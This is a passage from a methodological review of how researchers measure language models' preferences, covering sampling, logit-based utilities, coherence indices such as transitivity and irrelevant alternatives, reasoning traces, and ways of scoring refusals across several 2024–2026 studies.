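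Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of finer structure, from two patterns that their fitting procedure does not impose. When they varied the amount of a good, such as years of healthy life for a named person, GPT-4o's utilities closely followed a logarithmic curve, though the researchers dropped goods for which the curve fitted badly. They also compared the utility of a gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, and found that the mismatch shrank as models became more capable.

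Another of their tests used open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is a harder test than predicting more A-or-B answers, because the utilities have to carry over to a different kind of question. How strong a result 60 percent is depends on how many options each question had, since picking at random would score 50 percent with two options and 10 percent with ten.

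### Repeatable within a model, different between models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) examined repetition directly in nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers described a traveller and a departure airport and asked the model to write a probability for each of 300 possible destinations. Each run therefore produced a list of probabilities, whereas the studies above recorded a single choice per run. The researchers repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2, and ran similar experiments with restaurants and household products.

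The most probable destinations settled quickly. In Llama-3.3-70B, the top-five lists from two runs of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical lists, and about half of the pairs matched exactly. The less probable destinations kept changing places, but new ones had nearly stopped appearing after three to six runs. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, needed 17 runs to reach that point.

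Some of this stability comes from the low temperature. If only two tokens are possible, one with a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 has a probability of 0.986 at 0.2. But the low temperature cannot explain all of the stability, because the overlap of the top-five lists was 0.81 at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.93 at 0.2 in the same test.

Answers differed between models when Huang and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama across 20 descriptions of travellers. The models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most probable destination in 30 percent of cases, and the 8-billion model agreed with them in 5 and 20 percent. The top-five lists of any two sizes had an average overlap of 0.12 or less. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, so an experimenter who tested only one could easily have assumed that other models would choose the same destinations.

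Repeating a prompt is a weak test of preference because every run draws from the same distribution, and the answer frequencies stabilize whatever that distribution is. A coin's frequency of heads also stabilizes, and a model that always answers A is perfectly repeatable. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they cannot show whether the answer would stay the same if the prompt changed. In the airport experiment, changing the traveller's age group moved the probabilities about as much as replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the 405-billion-parameter one. Mazeika and colleagues got very different utilities from one Llama model when they told it to answer as different politicians.

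*Utility Engineering* also reports that more capable models have more similar utilities, which seems to conflict with the disagreement between models. The options probably account for much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues correlated utilities over a list that runs from asteroid impacts to falling global poverty, and two models can agree on most of such a list while disagreeing about every close comparison. Huang and colleagues looked at the top few of 300 airports, where most comparisons are close.

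## Reading the choice from token probabilities

Repeated sampling estimates a probability that the model has already computed, so an experimenter who can read the token probabilities doesn't need to count answers. When the choice probability is 0.51, a majority vote needs about 6,800 runs to settle which option the model favors, while reading the probability takes one pass through the network. For each open-weight model, Mazeika and colleagues could have covered their 8,965 pairs in about 18,000 passes, one for each order of the options in each pair, instead of collecting roughly 180,000 answers.

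### From a list of probabilities to a choice

The experimenter gives each option a single-token label and words the prompt so that the label comes first in the answer. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used the labels 1 and 2 for two descriptions of wrongdoing and told five models to reply with only the number of the worse one. The experimenter then reads the model's next-token probabilities for the two labels and divides each probability by their sum. If label A has a probability of 0.56 and label B has 0.24, the other 0.20 belongs to other tokens, and the choice probability of A is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70.

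Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same letter, for example with and without a space in front. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all tokens that match the label, ignoring spaces and capitalization. In Llama 3.1, this meant seven tokens for A and eight for B. This rule also counts the article "a" toward A. That is probably harmless after the words "I choose Option", but with a looser prompt the model might be starting a phrase such as "a balanced portfolio".

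Dividing by the sum hides how much probability went to other tokens, so the experimenter should also report that share. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, the two labels together held 99.99 percent of the probability on average in GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, 98.9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 98.4 percent in Llama 4. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 24 percent to other tokens. If such a model's probability of choosing A is 0.70 after the division, its raw probabilities are about 0.53 for A and 0.23 for the other label. Its final answer could be A anywhere from 53 to 77 percent of the time, depending on which answers the other tokens would have led to.

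Probability missing from the option letters isn't always a sign of refusal. Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to put formatting characters, such as the asterisks that produce bold type, before the letter, so the choice comes one token later. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) suggest as a rough standard that the split between the options becomes meaningful when together they hold more than about 75 percent of the probability, and is hard to interpret when they hold only 30 percent.

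### Logits as utilities

Softmax sampling amounts to adding Gumbel noise to each logit and writing the token with the highest total, which for token i is

U<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub> + T ε<sub>i</sub>

where u<sub>i</sub> is the logit, which serves as the utility, T is the temperature and ε<sub>i</sub> is the noise, drawn separately for each token.

Buchanan and Foster prove the equivalence by integrating over the noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a shorter argument. If ε is Gumbel noise, then e<sup>−ε</sup> has the same distribution as the waiting time, in minutes, for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The token with the highest U<sub>i</sub> also has the lowest e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub></sup> / exp(u<sub>i</sub> / T), which is the waiting time for an event that happens exp(u<sub>i</sub> / T) times a minute on average. Each token therefore behaves like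 a bell that rings at random at its own rate, and the model writes the token whose bell rings first. If A's bell rings seven times a minute on average and B's rings three times, A's rings first with probability 7/10. With any number of tokens, the probability that a token's bell rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

Economists have used this formula since Daniel McFadden introduced it in the early 1970s. With human subjects, they have to assume the shape of the noise and then infer the utilities from choices. If they assume normally distributed noise, they get Thurstone's model instead of this formula, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out. With an open-weight language model, the sampling rule fixes the noise and the experimenter can read u<sub>i</sub> directly.

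Researchers sometimes mean different things by the noise term. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to a model's choices to estimate its willingness to pay. The paper uses a temperature of zero, at which sampling adds no noise, and justifies this by saying that the noise term represents unobserved differences between dilemmas. Repeating a question would not reveal that kind of noise, and lowering the temperature would not remove it.

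The equivalence holds for any logits, including those of a network with random weights or a model completing a spelling exercise. So far, then, "utility" is only another name for a logit. A single prompt can't test whether the name is justified, because its logits always form a ranking. Suppose that in three separate prompts a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each time by a logit gap of 0.847. Softmax describes each choice exactly, and the two labels within each prompt can be assigned utilities, but no single set of values for x, y and z fits all three prompts.

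Buchanan and Foster therefore add an assumption that the data can contradict:

u<sub>i</sub> = κ V<sub>i</sub> + ζ

V<sub>i</sub> is the value of the option labeled i, and κ is a scale factor that is the same in every prompt. ζ can differ between prompts but is the same for every label within a prompt, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts B's logit from A's. If V is a real property of the option, it should not change when the option appears under another letter or beside a different alternative.

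### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption on seven open-weight and five commercial models, none of which reasoned before answering. The options were 170 portfolios with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent. For most tests, they asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any constant advantage from being listed first.

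They scored the models on six indices, three of which range from 0 to 1. Completeness is the share of probability that the model assigns to the labels. Label invariance, which they call reflexivity, is measured with prompts in which A and B are the same portfolio. It equals twice the smaller of the two choice probabilities, so an even split scores 1 and a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares the odds of A against B before and after a third portfolio, worse than both, is added to the menu. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2 / (1 + k), so a threefold change scores 0.5.

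The other three indices are averages of pass-or-fail tests. A model passes the monotonicity test if it gives the higher probability to a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk. It passes the transitivity test if, whenever it chooses portfolio A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. In the continuity test, the researchers take a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio and change it in steps into one that the model ranks above the reference. The model passes if its preference switches at an intermediate step.

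All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other four indices.

| Model | Completeness | Label invariance | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
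| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

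Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' choices follow the economic content of a menu but also depend on features that should not matter. They call irrelevant alternatives the weakest index, although label invariance is lower in eleven of the twelve models. A label invariance score near zero means the model almost always gives the same letter when the two portfolios are identical. As they point out, this costs an investor nothing, but the same bias can decide the choice between two different portfolios of nearly equal value.

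The contrast between the strong and weak indices comes partly from how they work. A pass-or-fail test ignores any error that leaves the probability on the right side of one half. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 on irrelevant alternatives corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 5.6. That change can lower a choice probability from 0.70 to 0.29, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.95. Continuity is especially easy to pass because the path starts and ends on opposite sides of the reference portfolio, so a model fails only if its choice switches before the first intermediate step or after the last. Part of the transitivity test was also easy for the open-weight models. In a third of their comparisons, one portfolio was better in both respects, and the models always chose it.

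The graded indices give decisive models worse scores because doubling every logit squares the factor by which the odds change. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score on irrelevant alternatives and the smallest κ, which is the amount an extra unit of value raises the logit. Its κ is 0.039, compared with 1.482 for Gemma 4, which has the worst score. Raising the temperature before computing the index would improve both models' scores without changing their logits.

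But scale is only part of the explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same tastes, with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the scores on irrelevant alternatives were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. The larger scale alone would have lowered the κ = 4 score only to about 0.80, so the third portfolio must also have disturbed that copy's valuations more.

### Estimating a taste for risk

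Because logits give the size of a preference as well as its direction, Buchanan and Foster could estimate how each model trades return against risk. They assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β (σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that the model is risk averse. The estimate was positive for all twelve models and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011.

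One portfolio has a return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent, and a second has twice as much of each. A model prefers the second if its β is below about 0.0077. The formula gives a probability of about 0.90 for the riskier portfolio with the estimates for Qwen 3 14B, and about 0.57 for the safer one with those for Ministral 3 8B. Majority answers would show that the two models disagree, but not that Ministral is close to indifferent. Ministral's estimate is also fragile. Presenting the same information in a more compact layout lowered its β from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to reverse its choice in this example.

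For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in logit gaps. However, the researchers had picked pairs with large and varied differences in return and risk to make the estimates precise. On pairs drawn at random from the same grid, the formula explained 48 to 71 percent. More similar portfolios leave less variation to explain, so some drop is expected, and the estimates of β changed little. Still, factors other than this utility function account for a good part of the variation in logit gaps in ordinary comparisons.

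Nobody knows a language model's true risk aversion, so Buchanan and Foster also created two models whose risk aversion they knew. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce the logit gaps that a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045 would imply. On portfolios outside the training set, their method recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. Because the models were trained to follow the formula, this shows that the estimation works when the formula is true. It is weaker evidence about models not trained to follow it.

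### Reading logits and counting answers

To estimate β for an open-weight model, Buchanan and Foster ran 1,360 passes, one for each of 680 pairs in each order. For a commercial model, they used 400 pairs in both orders and asked each question 20 times, for 16,000 answers. For the six indices, they asked the Claude and GPT models each question 20 to 50 times, but read the choices of Google's model from the token probabilities that the company provides.

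Counting answers works well for estimating β, because the estimate combines thousands of answers and depends most on close comparisons, but it measures large logit gaps poorly. A model that picks A with probability 0.99 (a logit gap of 4.6) gives 20 identical answers 82 percent of the time, and one that picks A with probability 0.9999 (a gap of 9.2) nearly always does, so their tallies are usually the same. The score on irrelevant alternatives depends on changes in the logit gap, so the scores of the Claude and GPT models are less reliable than those of the open-weight models.

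Sampling error can also affect measured transitivity, because the estimate for a near-tie may fall on the wrong side of one half. This may explain some of the cycles behind Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.857, the lowest score in the table, but probably not all of them, since Claude 4.6 Sonnet and both GPT models reached 1.000 under the same procedure.

### Model belief

A model that answers freely names its choice within a sentence instead of starting with a label. Asked which brand of nappies it would buy, it writes something like "I would choose to buy Pampers", and the words before the brand vary from run to run. Sun and Zhang (2026) extend the method to such answers in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. They define the pivot token as the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. The software records the probabilities of all the options at that position, and the experimenter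 divides each by their sum. Sun and Zhang call the result "model belief", but take no position on whether language models have beliefs.

The probability a model gives a brand differs between runs because the words before the brand name differ. Suppose half of a model's runs open with "I would choose" and then give Pampers a probability of 0.9, while the other half open with "Based on the information provided, I would choose" and give it 0.5. The average probability is 0.7, and the model also chooses Pampers in 70 percent of runs, because it does so in 90 percent of the first half and 50 percent of the second.

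Sun and Zhang prove that the model's average belief in each option always matches how often it chooses that option in the long run. Belief is defined as the chance that the model picks each option, given the words before the pivot. Averaging this chance over all possible openings, weighted by how often they occur, gives the overall chance of the choice. The proof requires unbiased sampling, which means a temperature of 1 and no cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. At other temperatures, the openings appear with the wrong frequencies, so the average belief can shift even though temperature does not change the logits at any given point in the text.

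Belief has a lower variance because it leaves out the last random draw. If b is the belief in an option on a given run, then

variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b (1 − b)

The final term is the randomness of drawing one option from known probabilities. In the example, a recorded choice of 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Belief is always 0.2 above or below its average, so its variance is 0.04. The experimenter therefore needs about five times as many recorded choices as recorded beliefs for the same precision. Recording beliefs loses this advantage if the text before the pivot already determines the choice, so that every belief is close to 0 or 1. This can happen when a model reasons at length first.

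To measure the saving, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither. They held Huggies at 30 cents each, varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, and ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times. The pivot came at the sixth token on average. They fitted a standard demand model to 13 of the prices. Using all 1,000 runs per prompt, choices and beliefs both gave a price coefficient of −0.463, so each extra cent cuts the odds of choosing Pampers over Huggies by about 37 percent.

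With one run per price, the estimates from beliefs averaged −0.468. Those from choices averaged −8.754 and varied wildly, probably because such a small set of answers often switches from one brand to the other at a single price, which makes the fitted curve jump suddenly. To come within 10 percent of the full-sample coefficient 95 percent of the time, the researchers needed 5 runs per price with beliefs and 93 with choices. To come within 5 percent, they needed 16 with beliefs and 383 with choices. They therefore claim that using beliefs cuts computation by up to a factor of 20. The saving depends on the model and the question, and on the newer GPT-5.2 it was about sixfold.

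Since belief and choice frequency agree in the long run, measuring belief gives the experimenter the same information about the model as enough sampling would, with less computation. There is no more reason to treat a belief of 0.7 as the model's real preference than to treat 700 answers out of 1,000 that way.

Sun and Zhang also tried requiring a one-word answer, which puts the pivot at the start and makes it easy to find. The demand curve became steeper, with more of its values near 0 and 1. Asking for one letter therefore affects the choice as well as making it easier to read, so a forced-choice experiment measures how the model chooses when it must answer at once.

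### Probabilities the model states

An experimenter could also ask the model to state its probabilities, but these can differ too much from its actual choices to be used as choice probabilities. Sun and Zhang repeated their study with a prompt asking GPT-4o for a percentage for each option. Its stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 42 and 49 percent at every price. When it had to choose, it chose Pampers almost every time at prices below 30 cents and much less often at high prices. This result covers only one model and one product.

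Some researchers prefer stated probabilities for purposes other than measuring the model's own choices. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, uses them to simulate how people answer surveys. It cites earlier findings that token probabilities are much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is, and that stated distributions match human opinion better. A stated distribution that predicts a population's answers well can still predict the model's own answers poorly.

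Huang and colleagues used stated probabilities for their 300 airports mainly because they judged that reading logits and sampling single choices were both infeasible at the scale of their experiments. They argue that stated distributions are good enough for studying whether a model repeats itself. Given the nappy study, their results should not be taken to show which airports the models would choose.

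### Missing probabilities

Many experimenters cannot get token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide them. OpenAI's practice varies. Buchanan and Foster sampled responses from GPT-4o because, they write, OpenAI exposes no token probabilities. But Sun and Zhang read them from GPT-4o, and Wasson and colleagues read them from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

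Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that access to token probabilities depends on the exact model and settings. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered them for its reasoning models since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting an empty list from both models when requesting a fixed output format as well. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes a request that worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. These reports may be out of date, but an experimenter can check a given model with a single request.

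Providers that release probabilities usually list only the top few tokens. Wasson and colleagues retrieved 5 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, 8 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. Suppose A has a probability of 0.999, the fifth token listed has 0.0001, and B is missing. B's probability is then at most 0.0001, so the choice probability of A is at least 0.9999. This bound is precise enough to test for cycles, but not to estimate utilities or compute a score on irrelevant alternatives, because the logit gap could be 9 or 20.

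Options that take several tokens are harder to compare. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a long description tends to score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to preference. Two options may also begin with the same token, in which case the first token can't distinguish them. Sun and Zhang allow the pivot to be the shortest run of tokens that identifies an option. With only a few options, single-token labels are simpler.

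### A label's logit and an outcome's value

When an option is labeled with a single token such as A, the probability of that token reflects everything that makes it likely to come next, including the letter itself and its place in the list. Wasson and colleagues say that treating a first-token probability as a preference "is an assumption", and the portfolio experiment shows how wrong it can be. When both labels stood for the same portfolio, any difference between their logits had to come from something other than value. In most of the models, that difference was large enough to determine the answer almost completely.

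A large logit gap may not mean a large difference between the options. Lovering and colleagues described a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and had GPT-4o complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn blindly. The correct probability of red is about 50 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent, as if its task were to name the more likely colour. A model that treats a preference question this way would put nearly all its probability on whichever option is slightly better. Its logits would rank the options correctly but give almost no information about how much better one is than the other.

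## When the model writes or reasons before it answers

A first-token probability describes a model that has to answer immediately. But chatbots usually respond to a request for a decision with a few sentences, and many current models write long reasoning before they answer. The choice a reader would infer from the full text can differ from the one the first token suggests.

### First tokens and full answers

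*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways a first-token reading goes wrong. The model may start with words that aren't a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that only looks like one, as in "A possible answer could be C". The reading can also go wrong when the model refuses or hedges. A model about to decline still gives A and B some small probability, and dividing each by their sum produces a choice the model would never have written.

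Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most likely first label differed from the choice in the written answer for six open-weight models. They asked 414 opinion questions from American surveys, each with the options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to extract the written choice. The two differed in 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain much of the difference, since the smaller model refused up to 51.4 percent of the time. When the prompt included a sample answer of C, Llama 2 70B's most likely first label was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

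The sequel, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used knowledge questions to test whether first-token or written answers were more stable. The two differed on 10.2 percent of questions for Mistral 7B, the lowest rate, and 56.8 percent for Gemma 7B, the highest. Shuffling the options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers in every model except Mistral, where the two were equally stable. Adding the options "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer" changed the first-token answers to as many as 70 percent of the questions in the Llama and Gemma models, but changed the written answers much less often. Some of this happened because Llama 2 starts every answer with a blank token and Gemma usually starts with the word "Answer". Reading a later token helped only slightly.

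Refusals also improve the bias scores of written answers. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one section on moral scenarios, so it got a perfect score on the paper's measure of bias towards particular answer letters. Refusing regardless of the order of the options is consistent, but it isn't evidence of a stable preference among them.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones mostly give a bare label when told to. The five models that Wasson and colleagues tested did so, though Gemini sometimes gave a little probability, never more than 0.074 percent, to words such as "Both" and "Neither". Llama 3.1 70B was an exception in the portfolio experiment, so an experimenter still has to check that a model gives only a label.

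A model that follows the answer format might still choose differently if it could write first. Once a model reasons, its first token is a very weak predictor of its final answer. Gemma 4 31B gives nearly all its probability to a single first token, but *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that forcing it to start with a less likely one barely changed how often its final answer was correct. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which uses first-token probabilities to measure confidence, notes that they do not give the probability of the answer a model reaches after reasoning.

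### One line of reasoning and many

A model that reasons first randomly draws a reasoning trace (the text of one line of reasoning), then randomly draws an answer that depends on that trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) represents these steps as two separate distributions. The choice probability is an average over everything the model might write first, as with the varying openings in Sun and Zhang's nappy study.

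Suppose a model picks x with probability 0.99 after 70 percent of its reasoning traces, and picks y with probability 0.99 after the other 30 percent. The choice probability of x is then 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.696. An experimenter who generates one trace and reads the probability of x as the final label will see either 0.99 or 0.01. Drawing the final label 1,000 times after the same trace only gives an estimate of that same 0.99 or 0.01.

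It seems common for models to be almost certain of an answer after reasoning. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, a model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. The probability of its answer was somewhat below 1 in the first round and close to 1 in every later round. On one set of questions about images, reasoning traces that mentioned the eventual answer more often tended to end with higher confidence in it, even when it was wrong. The final probability therefore partly reflects how one-sided the preceding text is.

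The experimenter should resample whole traces, starting each run from the bare question, and record the share of runs that end in each option. Averaging the final label's probability over the traces, as the model-belief method does, would reduce the number of runs needed in the example by only about 5 percent, because nearly all the randomness is between traces.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how much traces can differ. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant and ran each prompt 100 times. Across eight prompts they chose because the answers varied, the model said yes 46.3 percent of the time on average. They restarted the reasoning from different sentences and found, for instance, that calling the applicant overqualified pushed the final answer towards no. Restarting partway through shows where a trace settles the choice, but the restarted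 runs share an opening, so an experimenter shouldn't count them as independent answers.

Relying on a single trace is especially misleading in a test for cycles. Suppose the three-option model reasons before it answers, and its choice probabilities over whole traces are still 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845. With one trace per pair, it produces a cycle 15.2 percent of the time, just as it did with single answers. But if every trace ends in near-certainty about the answer, all three choices in the cycle will look like firm preferences. An experimenter who discards weak preferences before counting cycles would keep this one, even though it comes entirely from which traces happened to be sampled.

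### Immediate and reasoned choices on the same questions

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off because they could not extract token probabilities after the model had reasoned. They leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive. Two other studies directly compare immediate and reasoned choices.

Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment on four small open-weight models, this time telling them to explain their reasoning before choosing. In the table, the number before each slash is the estimate without reasoning, and the number after it is the estimate with reasoning. The position bias is the average logit advantage of the option listed first and labeled A, κ is the number of logits per unit of portfolio value, and β is risk aversion.

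| Model | Position bias | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 / 2.628 | 0.039 / 0.182 | 0.0091 / 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 / 1.520 | 0.098 / 0.237 | 0.0114 / 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 / 2.134 | 0.249 / 0.260 | 0.0079 / 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 / −1.141 | 0.311 / 0.608 | 0.0031 / 0.0039 |

Reasoning before answering increased the bias toward an option's position in all four models, and in Qwen the bias also changed direction. Larger logits explain only part of the increase, because the bias still grew in every model after it was divided by κ, which converts it to roughly percentage points of expected return. On that scale, it rose from 4.5 to 14.4 in Llama. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may be a rationalization of the position bias.

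Reasoning also changed the estimated taste for risk, though in no consistent direction. In the earlier choice between a portfolio with a 6 percent return and one with twice the return and twice the risk, the new estimates imply that Llama and Ministral would switch from the safer portfolio to the riskier one. The rise in κ is harder to interpret. If the logits come from the final letter after a single trace, they would be large even if the model's choices varied a lot between traces.

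In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) compared six newer models with reasoning off and on. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They paired each version with the same 30 other statements and had the models make 20 forced choices per pair. If a model's values are coherent, making a statement more desirable should never make the model choose it less often. The table gives the share of seven-step sequences in which the win rate never fell and the share with a statistically significant trend, both without and with reasoning.

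| Model | Win rate never fell | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% / 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% / 80.1% | 63.5% / 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% / 74.0% | 89.6% / 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% / 70.7% | 79.1% / 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less incoherent, and the first column supports this in five of the six models. However, a flat sequence also passes that test. If a model rejects all seven versions every time, its win rate stays at zero and so never falls. With reasoning on, at least 22 percent of Opus's sequences passed without a significant trend, and the share with a trend fell in all six models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models rejecting or accepting every version of a statement,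 which is little evidence of how they order the versions.

The gains also depended heavily on the subject. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56 to 90 percent for statements about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent for statements about religion.

### Free text and forced labels

An experimenter who lets the model write freely needs a way to turn the text into a choice. Searching for an option's letter or wording is unreliable. In *My Answer is C*, this method classified 55 percent of the opinion answers correctly, compared with 99 percent for a classifier trained on about 1,000 hand-labeled answers.

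Experimenters now more commonly have a second language model read the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that recent models can judge whether a free answer matches a reference answer about as reliably as people can, but agree poorly with human graders when given no reference. Matching an answer to one of two listed options resembles the first, easier task. Hedged answers are difficult to classify, and an experimenter should check a sample of them by hand.

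Requiring a model to answer with a label avoids the grading problem but can change the result, as it did for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in an experiment that asked them to choose between pairs of tasks. The twelve tasks ranged from writing a short poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants, and included doing nothing. The experimenter used five wordings of the question and two response formats. In one format, the models wrote up to 1,000 tokens, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified the choice. In the other, the software restricted the answer to one of the two options.

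For each model, the free-text and forced-label formats put the same tasks above doing nothing and the same tasks below it. The size of the ratings differed between formats, by more than sampling error for some tasks. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks were imprecise. The forced format produced an answer for every pair, but a model that would decline both tasks may have no settled view about which is worse. The free-text format also gave the models room to reason, so the comparison can't separate the effects of reasoning and being able to refuse. Letting the models reason before forcing a label would help separate them.

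What counts as a preference is less clear in longer answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares two estimates of how five small models ranked 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. One estimate comes from short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and the other from longer answers in which the models had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important values first. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the method, because the order of a model's arguments is a different kind of evidence from a decision.

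### Scoring refusals and statements of no preference

Models often decline to choose when the prompt allows it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models. Offering these options may encourage models to use them, but a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time.

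The experimenter can treat a refusal as missing data, as indifference or as a third option. Suppose the experimenter asks a model to choose between x and y 20 times, and it chooses x seven times, chooses y three times and refuses ten times. Dropping the refusals gives a probability of 0.70 for x, based on only ten answers. Splitting the refusals evenly between the options gives x 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Treating refusal as a third option gives 0.35 for x, 0.15 for y and 0.50 for neither.

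To see how refusals affect cycles, suppose the three-option model refuses half the time on every pair and otherwise chooses as before. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 sets of three options, with one answer per pair.

| Treatment of a refusal | Completeness | Cycles per 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Not measured | 19, all among the 125 sets with no refusals |
| Indifference, settled by a coin flip | 1 by construction | 226 |
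| Indifference, recorded as a tie | 1 by construction | 19, but 557 sets fit no ranking |
| Third option | 0.50 | 19, with refusals in 875 sets |

If refusals are treated as missing data, 15.2 percent of the sets that the experimenter can test contain cycles, but only 1.9 percent of all sets do. Reporting the second figure makes the model look much more consistent. Replacing refusals with coin flips raises the rate to 22.6 percent.

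Recorded ties cause the same problem here as they did with thresholds. More than half of the sets contradict a textbook ranking, though few contain a cycle. The third-option treatment leaves the cycle count at 19 and also shows how often the model declined to choose. Experimenters cannot measure completeness with software that accepts only the listed labels, because the score is always 1.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a version of the coin-flip treatment. They observed that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say that they are picking at random. Their formula therefore assumes that the model flips a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows the softmax rule:

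P(x over y) = α / 2 + (1 − α) q

where q is the choice probability when the model does choose. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.70, this gives the 0.60 of the example. Estimating α from the data is better than fixing it in advance, but the formula still treats a refusal as indifference.

Discarding refusals can change a study's conclusion. Mahajan and colleagues compared language models' rankings of abstract values with rankings inferred from their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and then discarded them. When they also allowed and discarded neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Both results come from the same models, so a reported match between stated values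 and choices means little unless the researchers report how many answers they discarded.

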